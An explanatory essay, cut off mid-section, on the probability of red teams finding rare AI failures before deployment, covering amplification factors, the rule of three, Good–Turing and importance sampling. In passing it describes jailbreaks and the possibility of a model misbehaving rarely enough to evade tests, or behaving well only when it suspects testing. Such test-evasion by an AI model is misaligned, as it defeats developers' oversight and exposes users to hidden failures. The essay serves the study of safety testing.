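# Can red teaming find rare AI failures before deployment does? The probabilistic arguments

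## What it means to find a failure before users do

Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs or situations in which an AI model fails. Developers red-team their models before release because ordinary tests are too small to reveal rare but important failures. Suppose a model for medical questions recommends ten times the right dose of a drug in one of every ten million queries. Its developer tests it on 100,000 queries before release, and the public then sends it a billion. The expected number of overdose recommendations in the test is 100,000 divided by ten million, or 0.01, so the chance of seeing even one is about 1%. The expected number after release is 100.

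The 100,000 test queries in this story can be a fair sample of what users ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets aside distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs used in testing and those in deployment, and points out that tests can miss failures because of scale alone. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

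A billion queries is a modest figure. By mid-2025 ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which draws on an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At that rate, the 100,000-query test equals about three and a half seconds of traffic, and a once-in-ten-million failure would occur about 250 times a day. The volume has probably grown since, because ChatGPT went from just over 700 million weekly users then to more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief relaying a Bloomberg report. If each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the total is now more than four billion a day. That estimate may be low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that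 people use the product more often over time.

Deployment traffic is the queries and tasks that a model receives in real use. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a query drawn from this traffic produces a given failure. For the overdose, p is 10⁻⁷. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an output counts as a failure, so p depends on the judge as well as the model. A judge that flags every dosing error will give a larger p than one that flags only tenfold overdoses. Unlike ordinary test queries, red-team queries are not a sample of deployment traffic. A red team can find a failure before users do only if its queries are much more likely than users' queries to cause it.

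### Two ways for a failure to be rare

The overdose might be rare because the query that causes it is rare. Perhaps the model always misreads one odd way of writing a unit, and one query in ten million contains it. If that notation comes from a single hospital's software, the hundred overdoses will cluster together. Or the query might be common, such as a parent asking how much fever medicine to give a child, and the model might answer it correctly almost always but dangerously on very rare occasions. This can happen because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word and usually draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

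To separate the two, Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query: the chance that one sampled output to that fixed query shows the failure. Write it e(x) for a query x. The failure probability is then the average of e(x) over deployment traffic D:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,e(x)\,]$$

Models with the same average elicitation probability can fail in very different ways. In one model, one query in ten million has an elicitation probability of 1 and every other query has 0. Repeating a harmless query teaches the tester nothing, so the tester has to find the bad one. In another model, every query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁷. Searching for a better query doesn't help there, because every query is equally likely to produce the bad output. The tester needs to draw more samples, or make the bad output more common and then correct the estimate for that change.

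Mixtures are possible too. If one query in a thousand has an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand, and the rest have none, p is again 10⁻⁷. But a red team that can recognise the risky queries should see the failure after about ten thousand samples instead of ten million. Real models seem closer to this case. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including queries the model usually refuses, and that the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk.

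Researchers have also studied each kind of rarity in isolation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had small language models always output their most likely next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The only randomness was therefore in the input, which they drew from distributions such as strings of code or of English words. They estimated how often a model would output a given token, for tokens whose true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Establishing those true probabilities took more than four billion random inputs for each model and distribution. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead held the prompt fixed and let only the completion vary. They asked, for instance, how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read.

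A developer can't tell from a single bad deployment transcript whether the query or the output was rare. Running the same query a few thousand more times usually settles this, at least roughly, and helps the developer decide whether to look for related queries or examine the outputs to ordinary queries more closely.

### Finding one failure, measuring the rate, clearing the model

People who test a model for rare failures may be trying to find an example, estimate the failure rate p, or show that p is small enough for release. A method that works well for one of these goals can be useless for another, and much confusion about red teaming comes from mistaking one kind of result for another.

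An experiment in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) clearly shows the difference between finding an example of a failure and knowing its rate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and counted any fall as a catastrophic failure. From ordinary starting positions, the median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They then built a model to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall, and used it to choose which positions to test. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped to 33.

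Knowing only that the search found a fall after 33 episodes, we can't tell whether the agent falls once in 33 attempts, once in 110,000, or once in a billion, because the search's hit rate depends on how good the search is as well as on how bad the agent is. Uesato and colleagues state the extreme case as a proposition that the searcher needing the fewest attempts on average always tries the one starting position where failure is most likely. Its hit rate is therefore the maximum failure chance over all starting positions, while the failure probability is the average. Two models could both have a maximum of 1 while one has an average of 10⁻⁷ and the other 10⁻¹², and the optimal searcher would have the same hit rate on both.

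Estimating the failure rate takes much more testing than finding one failure. On the humanoid, using the same predictor, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for ordinary sampling. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to weight every kind of failure by how often it occurs, including kinds that the searcher finds dull or hard to reach.

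An example of a failure proves that p is above zero, provided the input could occur in real use. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. One credible example of such behaviour may be enough to stop a release, but for most failures it is not. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) give the case of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Anyone who trains such a network is unlikely to produce one that never makes a mistake, so the manufacturer learns nothing new from finding that a mistake exists. It needs to know the probability of a mistake to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell.

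It is just as easy to read too much into a test that finds no failures. When p is far below one over the number of samples, the observed failure rate is almost always zero, so, as Wu and Hilton note, it can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Uesato and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they compared 50 humanoid agents by ordinary sampling. By the end of the evaluation, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test gave no grounds for choosing among those 36, although their true reliability differed severalfold.

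A clean test does put an upper bound on p, which a release decision needs. If n queries drawn fairly from deployment traffic produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For the medical model, 100,000 clean queries would put p below 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to about 30,000 overdoses over a billion queries. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million clean queries. Uesato and colleagues make the same point with a car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles before it could be reasonably confident that the car was worth deploying.

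Ordinary sampling is impractical for failures that must not happen even once. Suppose the developer wants the chance of any overdose in a billion queries to be under 1%. Then p has to be below 10⁻¹¹, and showing that by ordinary sampling would take some 300 billion clean queries, three hundred times as many as the deployment itself. This is the reason to look for a cleverer method. But the 3/n rule holds only for queries drawn from deployment traffic, so it does not apply to red-team queries. A thousand red-team queries that find no failure may be better evidence of safety than a thousand clean ordinary ones, or much worse, depending on how good the red team is at finding this particular failure.

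### How the question reached language models

Statisticians and physicists have had methods for estimating rare events since the middle of the twentieth century. In late 2018, two groups working separately applied them to neural networks, starting from opposite concerns. Uesato and colleagues were worried about testing that is too casual. Their humanoid agents had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and even a test of that length would have had more than a 5% chance of missing every fall by the median agent. They therefore learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often and, they hoped, for related reasons.

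Webb and colleagues, at Oxford, worried that formal verification, the established approach, is too strict because it checks whether any input at all violates a required property. This check takes a great deal of computation for a large network, and finding a violation doesn't show how robust the network is. They proposed estimating the probability of a violation under a stated distribution of inputs instead, and applied this to image classifiers and a network that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. They also argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability is below a threshold. They acknowledged that finding a violation proves that violations exist, whereas a search that finds none yields only a statistical estimate.

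In 2024 Mark Xu, writing for the Alignment Research Center, suggested treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and asking how likely it is to produce one on which the model behaves catastrophically. A team that has found nothing may still have had, say, a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an input with each attempt, and that chance is worth knowing even if nobody ever sees the input. Xu also points out that a harmful model could pass tests without being able to tell them from real use. It could misbehave at a constant rate, low enough to stay hidden in training but high enough to show up eventually in a much longer deployment. Experiments by Wu and Hilton, from the same organisation, followed later that year.

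The work then moved to commercial models. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, cite both 2018 papers as forerunners, but they wanted to use a small set of queries that had all failed to produce the behaviour to forecast how bad the worst query would be in a set many times larger. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) that looks entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts but works after a million.

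Dorman and colleagues, physicists at Nottingham, add a reason to expect most failures to be of this sort. Freshly trained language models often produce undesirable outputs. Further training and guardrails then make those outputs improbable without necessarily eliminating them. If that is right, then the better safety training works, the more of the remaining failures will be too rare to show up in an ordinary test. The physicists' demonstration uses a model with only eight million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They estimate the probability of a rare full-length completion to a given prompt, and plain sampling was the only existing method for this that they could compare theirs with.

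## How much better than chance the search must be

Suppose to begin with that the developer doesn't search at all and simply tests the model on ordinary queries. If each query has the same chance p of producing the failure, and no query affects another, then one query passes with probability 1 − p and n queries all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n \;\approx\; 1-e^{-np}$$

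The approximation is accurate when p is small and n is large. Jones and colleagues use a version in which each query xᵢ has its own elicitation probability e(xᵢ), so the product of the terms 1 − e(xᵢ) replaces (1 − p)ⁿ. If the queries are independent draws from deployment traffic, the two versions agree on average. In either case, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends on np, the expected number of failures. It is 63% when np is 1 and over 99% when np is 5.

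### What a clean test leaves open

The 3/n bound for a clean test, which statisticians call the rule of three, follows from this formula. If m ordinary queries produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have had a 5% chance. Setting e^(−mp) equal to 0.05 gives mp = ln 20, or about 2.996, so p ≈ 3/m. For the medical model, this bound could not rule out 30,000 overdoses. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

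The 95% is easy to misread. It means that a model with p above 3/m would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 3/m, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out a statement of the second kind. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

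$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so there are even odds that it will last as long again. Counting in queries instead of hours, a model that has passed 100,000 queries has a 50% chance of passing the next 100,000, and about one chance in 10,000 of getting through a billion.

The formula effectively gives every failure rate equal weight in advance, which seems harsh on a developer who has spent months training a model to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble with this assumption, but they think no quibble will close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, the observer is prepared to test a program for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will then run for a million hours without failing, which the observer must essentially believe before testing begins.

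A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a belief either. If a developer starts from ignorance and its methods have produced k products, all safe, it can put the chance that the next one is safe at (k + 1)/(k + 2). After ten safe releases, that chance is about 92%, provided the eleventh model resembles the first ten.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They concluded that engineers must either settle for much lower reliability targets or give up on confirming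 them by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, although one of its later parts recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Time is less of an obstacle for language models, because a developer can run test queries in parallel and doesn't have to wait for users to think of them. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a month in use but each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made far more testing feasible, which leaves doubts about whether the test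 set-up and the judge are trustworthy. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can afford.

But a popular chatbot receives far more than one input a month. Cheap computing allows large tests, but it also allows huge deployments, and the higher the ratio of deployment inputs to test inputs, the harder it is for testers to find rare failures first.

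### The race against users

Now let the red team choose its queries. The amplification factor, A, is how many times likelier a red-team query is to trigger a given failure than a deployment query. If a deployment query triggers the failure with probability p, a red-team query does so with probability Ap. All m red-team queries miss it with probability about e^(−Amp), and at least one of n deployment queries triggers it with probability about 1 − e^(−np). The chance that the failure escapes, meaning that testing misses it and deployment then meets it, is the product of the two:

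$$P(\text{escape}) = e^{-Amp}\,\bigl(1-e^{-np}\bigr)$$

This is a simple model made for this question, not a result from the literature. It assumes that queries are independent draws, that A stays constant throughout the search, that the judge detects every occurrence of the failure, and that the developer releases the same model the red team tested.

With 100,000 queries, a red team with A = 300 would find the medical model's overdose 95% of the time, and one with A = 460 would find it 99% of the time. So a search a few hundred times better than chance is good enough, if this is the only failure the developer worries about and the developer knows how rare it is.

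Usually the developer doesn't know. Common failures seldom escape, because the red team finds them. Extremely rare ones seldom escape either, because no user ever meets them. The trouble lies in between, and to locate it we need the effective test ratio, r = Am/n. This is the number of times the red team can expect to trigger the failure, divided by the number of times users can expect to. Writing x for np, the chance of escape is e^(−rx)(1 − e^(−x)). Its derivative is zero where e^(−x) = r/(1 + r), and putting that value back in gives the worst case over all possible p:

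$$\max_p P(\text{escape}) = \frac{r^r}{(1+r)^{1+r}}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 test queries and a billion deployment queries.

| r | A required | Worst-case chance of escape | Expected occurrences in deployment at the worst p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 (ordinary testing) | 99.9% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 3.5% | 0.095 |
| 37 | 370,000 | 0.98% | 0.027 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.37% | 0.010 |

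Once r is well above 1, the worst case is close to 0.37/r. Cutting the risk to a tenth therefore means multiplying either A or the number of red-team queries by ten.

The required A of 370,000 is far larger than the 460 that was enough for the overdose because a much rarer failure sets the worst case. At r = 37, that failure has a p of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so the red team has a 37% chance of missing it, but it has only a 2.6% chance of occurring in a billion queries. Some developers may not care about failures that unlikely. If they consider only failures that they would expect to occur at least once in deployment, an r of about 4.1 keeps the chance of escape below 1%, and A can drop to about 41,000.

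Since A and m enter only as a product, a red team can make up for a weaker search by running more queries. The search that found falling humanoids in 33 episodes was roughly 3,000 times as productive as ordinary sampling. With the same advantage on a chatbot, a red team would need about 12 million queries to reach r = 37 against a billion deployment queries. A larger deployment requires a larger product. At the mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT users send about 900 billion messages a year, so keeping r at 37 over a year with 100,000 test queries would require an A of more than 300 million.

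The closest forerunner of this calculation compares two kinds of testing. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked whether programmers should probe software for bugs ("debug testing") or run it on inputs that resemble real use ("operational testing"). For a program with a single rare failure, they found that probing gives the better result when

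$$d\,T_D > q\,T_R$$

Here d is the chance that a probing test triggers the failure, q is the chance that an ordinary input does, and A is the ratio d/q. T_D and T_R are the numbers of probing and ordinary tests that the budget allows. If deployment replaces the operational test, the condition becomes r > 1. Meeting this condition makes probing the better use of a test budget, but it is a poor standard for release because the worst-case chance of escape at r = 1 is still 25%.

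The independence assumptions overstate the red team's chance of success. Its queries often vary a single idea, and 100,000 such variations may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent attempts. A more serious problem is that the developer doesn't know A. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the red team's whole approach cannot trigger the overdose, perhaps because everyone on the team writes units in the standard way. Users are almost certain to trigger it, so the chance of escape is at least 5%, however many queries the team adds.

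### When a model can fail in many ways

A real model has many failure modes, each with its own probability pᵢ and its own amplification factor Aᵢ. The expected number of modes that escape is the sum of the separate chances:

$$\sum_i e^{-A_i m p_i}\,\bigl(1-e^{-n p_i}\bigr)$$

This holds even if the modes are related, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

The sum depends on how the Aᵢ vary as well as on their average. Suppose ten modes each occur once in 100 million deployment queries, or about ten times in a billion. If A is 370,000 for every mode, a red team making 100,000 queries is practically certain to find all ten. If A is instead 3.7 million for one mode and zero for the other nine, the average is the same, but the red team finds the first mode thousands of times and never finds the others, and all nine almost certainly reach users.

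A red team's hit rate doesn't show the difference, because it measures how often queries trigger any failure. A team that reports one failure per 20 queries may have found one weakness and spent the rest of its time confirming it. Frankl and colleagues call a version of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which programmers keep finding and repairing bugs that hardly ever affect users, so the program becomes no more reliable.

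They also show that counting discoveries can mislead in the other direction. In one of their examples, users trigger one failure once in 1,000 inputs and each of 19 others once in 10,000. The targeted tests are good at finding the first and almost useless for the rest. After 400 tests, ordinary testing has a 69% chance of having found at least one failure, compared with 64% for targeted testing. Yet targeted testing leaves the program more reliable, because it usually finds the most common failure. After 10,000 tests, ordinary testing leaves the more reliable program. It has cut the expected failure probability to 0.0007, compared with 0.0019 for targeted testing, which has probably missed all 19 of the rarer failures. The better method depends on the number of tests, and the best plan may be to switch methods partway through.

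Frankl and colleagues find that if the modes are equally common and the red team's total chance of hitting one of them is fixed, the best plan is to spread that chance evenly. If some modes are more common than others, a team with a single test should concentrate entirely on the most common one, and it should give more attention to the rarer ones as the number of tests it can run grows. A red team can't follow this advice exactly, because it would have to know the modes already, but the advice is still a reason to move the next thousand queries to a neglected area when the current one keeps yielding the same failure.

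Even a uniformly good search can let a failure mode through. Suppose there are 100 modes, each with an r of 37 and the worst possible p. Each has a 0.98% chance of escaping, so the expected number of escapes is about one. If the modes are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. To reduce the expected number to 0.01, r would have to be about 3,700, and A about 37 million.

The modes are unlikely to all have the worst possible p. Suppose instead that the 100 modes are spread evenly over ten powers of ten, from one in 10,000 queries to one in 100 trillion. Then about 0.12 modes escape on average at r = 37, compared with about 40 when the developer runs only 100,000 ordinary queries. On these assumptions a strong search prevents nearly all of the escapes, but a one-in-nine chance that at least one mode escapes may still be too high if that mode is catastrophic.

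The number of modes a model has depends partly on how its failures are repaired. Frankl and colleagues therefore avoid the word "fault" and use "failure region" for the set of failing inputs that a particular change to the program repairs. Two programmers may repair the same failure with different changes, and so divide the same program into different regions. If the developer of the medical model responds to one misread unit by teaching the model to handle every odd notation, all those notations count as one mode. If the repair covers only the notation that the red team reported, each of the others is a separate mode, and the red team has to find them all.

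### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A red team rarely knows how many failure modes there are, but it does know which ones it has found and how often. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, uses these counts to estimate the chance that the next query will produce a failure mode the test has missed. The estimate is the number of failure modes seen exactly once, divided by the number of queries. If 100,000 ordinary test queries reveal twelve failure modes, and five of these occurred once, the estimate is 5 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 50,000 failures from modes the test missed.

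The method works because the kinds seen once are a good guide to the kinds that only just failed to appear. A mode with probability pᵢ occurs exactly once in m queries with probability m pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(m−1). Adding this up over all modes and dividing by m gives

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$$

The expected total probability of the modes that none of the m queries finds is the same sum with m in place of m − 1, and the two sums are almost equal when m is large. The tester therefore doesn't have to assume how many modes exist or how common they are.

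The estimate covers only the total probability of the unseen modes. Those 50,000 failures could be of one kind or thousands, and they could be trivial or deadly. The size of the test also limits how small a probability the estimate can detect. If no kind of failure has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen modes could still have a total probability of a few in 100,000, for the same reason as in the rule of three.

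Red-team queries pose a worse problem, because the formula then estimates how likely the next red-team query is to find a new failure mode. Converting that probability into a rate for users would require knowing the amplification factors of modes that nobody has found. Modes with A = 0 contribute nothing to the estimate.

Red teams also learn as they go. Someone who finds a failure usually tries variations on it, so it soon occurs again and drops out of the count of failures seen once. The estimate falls, although the team has learned nothing about the rest of the model. If the team instead moves on after each discovery, it will see many failures only once, and the estimate will be too high. A team could generate some of its queries by a fixed procedure that doesn't respond to earlier results, and apply Good–Turing to those queries alone. The estimate would be valid for that procedure's queries,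 but not for users' queries.

### The rising price of the next discovery

Easy failures turn up first, so each new one tends to take more testing to find than the last. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution, so testers could fix every failure they saw for decades and still miss most of these faults.

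Butler and Finelli asked whether a developer could take a shortcut by repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. Using failure data from six programs, they fitted a trend in which each successive bug is rarer than the last by a constant factor. For the first program, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

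The best measurements of how the effort of finding new failures grows come from fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four years' worth of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. Adding machines finds the same bugs much faster, and 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in about six hours. But finding a steadily increasing number of new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require, say, twice as many machines as the last. For some programs even that was not enough. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the extra machines were simulated ones that shared every discovery instantly.

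Böhme and Falk explain the pattern by applying the formula from the start of this argument to each bug separately. A bug with probability pᵢ per input will almost certainly stay hidden until the number of inputs approaches 1/pᵢ, and will almost certainly appear soon after. If the bugs are spread evenly over powers of ten, each tenfold increase in inputs reveals about the same number of new ones, or about ten in the example of 100 modes above. The pattern depends on this spread, so it disappears if only one bug is left or if all the bugs are equally likely, and a developer can't assume either.

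Security researchers who read the results replied that it would be better to improve the fuzzer than to add machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of valid inputs, for example, can reach more of a program with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree. In the race formula, multiplying every Aᵢ by 100 has the same effect as sending 100 times as many queries, so a smarter search is worthwhile if it takes less than 100 times as much computing per query. A smarter search can also raise an Aᵢ that was zero, which more queries can't do. Another researcher, Henk Poley, was more optimistic and concluded that if the first bugs take so little computing to find, it is worth fuzzing everything a little.

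Attackers face diminishing returns too, including on language models. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google, having stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month. This doesn't limit ordinary chatbot users, who aren't looking for failures and supply the extra queries just by using the chatbot.

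### What favours the tester, and what favours deployment

A red team could not reach an A of 370,000 if all it could do was think up awkward questions and read one answer to each, but it can do more. In the earlier model, where one query in a thousand has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a bad answer and the rest have none, a team that recognises the risky queries and asks only those has an A of 1,000 from that alone. It can also ask the same question many times, whereas a user normally asks once and acts on the answer.

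To get further with that model, the tester has to deal with the randomness of its output. Developers have access to the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so they can calculate the probability of a given answer without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues did this for specific harmful answers. One pass through the model gives the probability, even if it is one in ten million. But this is the probability of one exact wording, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. Developers also have versions of their models with less safety training, which can write the test queries or produce the bad outputs more often.

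A tester who has the model's weights might be able to estimate the chance of a failure that nobody has triggered. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if an action scores too high in 20 respects at once. If the tester can find the internal features responsible for the high scores, and each is active on one input in 100, the chance that all 20 are active together is 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming they are independent, which is too small for any search to find such an input. The approach is still speculative, because in the Center's experiments it had not beaten importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event common and then correcting for the change.

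Deployment brings more queries than a red team can make, and also more varied ones. The public asks about things that no red team has considered, so A may be below 1 for some failures. A team that spends its time on weapons and cyberattacks will ask about children's medicines less often than parents do, so its 100,000 queries are less likely to reveal a failure involving those medicines than 100,000 ordinary ones.

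Some users are also searching for failures, and the Alignment Research Center warns that they may spend more on it than the red team did. Even a few such users can matter. Suppose the red team is 370,000 times better than ordinary users at triggering a failure, and 10,000 of the billion deployment queries come from people who are just as good. Those 10,000 queries add the equivalent of 3.7 billion ordinary ones. The effective test ratio falls from 37 to 7.9, and the worst-case chance of escape rises from 1% to 4.4%.

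Finally, users bring their own documents, software and habits, which the tester can't fully reproduce. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The difference between testing and use may matter more for a model that can detect it. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, as the Alignment Research Center fears an intelligent system might, A could be close to zero for the failures the developer most wants to find.

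## Turning a search for bad inputs into a probability

A red team's hit rate is its amplification factor, A, times the failure probability, p. Dividing the hit rate by A would give p, but the red team doesn't know A. Importance sampling avoids needing A by correcting for the search one query at a time. The tester draws queries from a distribution in which the failure is common, called the proposal, and scales down each failure by how much likelier its query is under the proposal than in deployment.

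### The importance-sampling identity

Write D(x) for the probability of query x in deployment traffic and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if the judge counts the model's answer to x as a failure, and 0 if not. Then

$$p=\sum_x D(x)F(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

The first sum is the failure probability of a model that always answers the same query in the same way. The second multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which doesn't change the sum as long as Q(x) is above zero for every deployment query that fails. The last expression is an average over the proposal Q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n queries from Q, adding up the importance weights D(x)/Q(x) for the ones that fail, and dividing by n.

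Suppose the medical model recommends an overdose whenever a query contains a certain odd notation for a unit, which one deployment query in ten million does. A tester puts that notation into half of the test queries and otherwise leaves them as users would write them. Queries with the notation are now five million times as common as in deployment, so each has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The model fails on about 500 of 1,000 test queries. The weights of those 500 sum to 10⁻⁴, and dividing by 1,000 gives 10⁻⁷, the correct failure probability.

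If the model's answers are random, F(x) is the verdict on one sampled answer, and the identity still holds on average. The proposal can then change the distribution of answers instead of the distribution of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by sampling from less safe versions of the model.

### How much testing it saves

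If a failure has probability p = 10⁻⁶ per query, a tester who draws n ordinary queries will see np failures on average. The relative error of their estimate of p (its standard deviation divided by the true value) is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures, which requires 10⁸ queries on average.

Now suppose a proposal triggers the failure 1% of the time, and every failing query has the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁶ divided by 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. Only the number of failures is random, so the tester again needs about 100 of them, which now takes only 10⁴ queries.

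Equal weights matter as much as the hit rate. Writing w(x) for the importance weight, the general formula is

$$(\text{relative error})^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\,w(x)^2F(x)\,]}{p^2}-1\right)$$

The formula squares the weights, so a few large ones can dominate. Suppose the failure has two equally common causes, and 1% of queries from the proposal still produce failures, but 99 of every 100 of those failures come from the first cause. Failures from the second cause then have weights about 100 times as large. By the formula, reaching a 10% error now takes about 250,000 queries, 25 times as many as before, although the hit rate hasn't changed. If the tester stops at 10,000 queries, there is a 37% chance that the second cause never appears.

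The perfect proposal would draw only failing queries, in proportion to how common they are in deployment. Every weight would then equal p, and one query would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it without already knowing p, but it is the ideal to aim for. Uesato and colleagues describe a searcher that always tries the single worst starting position. It may also have a perfect hit rate, but it is useless as a proposal because it never tries any other failing input. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance.

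### When the proposal misses half the failures

Suppose the total p is 10⁻⁶, with half of the overdoses coming from the odd notation and the other half from questions that mix two languages, which nobody on the red team thought of. Queries drawn from the proposal produce failures 1% of the time, always because of the notation, so each failure has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵. After 10,000 queries and about 100 failures, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, well below the true value.

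The sample shows no sign of the error, since the failures are plentiful, their weights are equal, and a second run will give nearly the same answer. A standard check is to average the weights of all the queries, failing or not. The average should be 1 if the proposal covers everything users ask, so this check can detect a proposal that misses a large part of the traffic. But the missing overdoses are one deployment query in two million, so they lower the average by 0.0000005, which is far too little to notice.

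Giving every possible query some chance of being drawn makes the estimate right on average over many runs, but a developer usually has time for only one. If the proposal produces one of the mixed-language failures once in a billion draws, the identity holds exactly, yet about 99,999 runs out of 100,000 will give half the true probability. In the remaining run, a single failure with a weight of 500 will push the estimate up to 5%, which is 50,000 times too high.

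Sampling until the estimate looks stable doesn't help either. The usual check estimates the variance from the sample itself. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), the estimate will probably pass this check by the time the sample reaches a size that depends only on the tolerance the tester chose, however hard the problem is.

A common precaution is to draw some of the test queries from deployment traffic. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the wild overestimate. But this does little to find the missing half, because mixed-language failures would turn up only once in 20 million draws. Getting the error on the total down to 10% would take about 500 million queries, five times as many as ordinary sampling.

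So a low estimate from importance sampling deserves much less trust than a high one. The estimate can't be negative and its average is at most p, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times p. If a tester with exact weights gets an estimate of 10⁻⁵, they can reasonably conclude with 95% confidence that p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, however badly they chose the proposal, and that may be enough to stop a release.

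Approving a model requires an upper bound on p, and that bound depends on the proposal. If no failing query can have a weight above W, and n draws from the proposal produce no failures, then we can be 95% confident that p is below 3W/n. For ordinary sampling W is 1, which gives the rule of three. To do better, the tester must know that the proposal makes every possible failing query more common than deployment does, including failures nobody has imagined.

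### Two searches that keep track of their own probabilities

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on their small deterministic models, counting any output of a given target token as a failure. They drew each input token independently, so D(x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in x.

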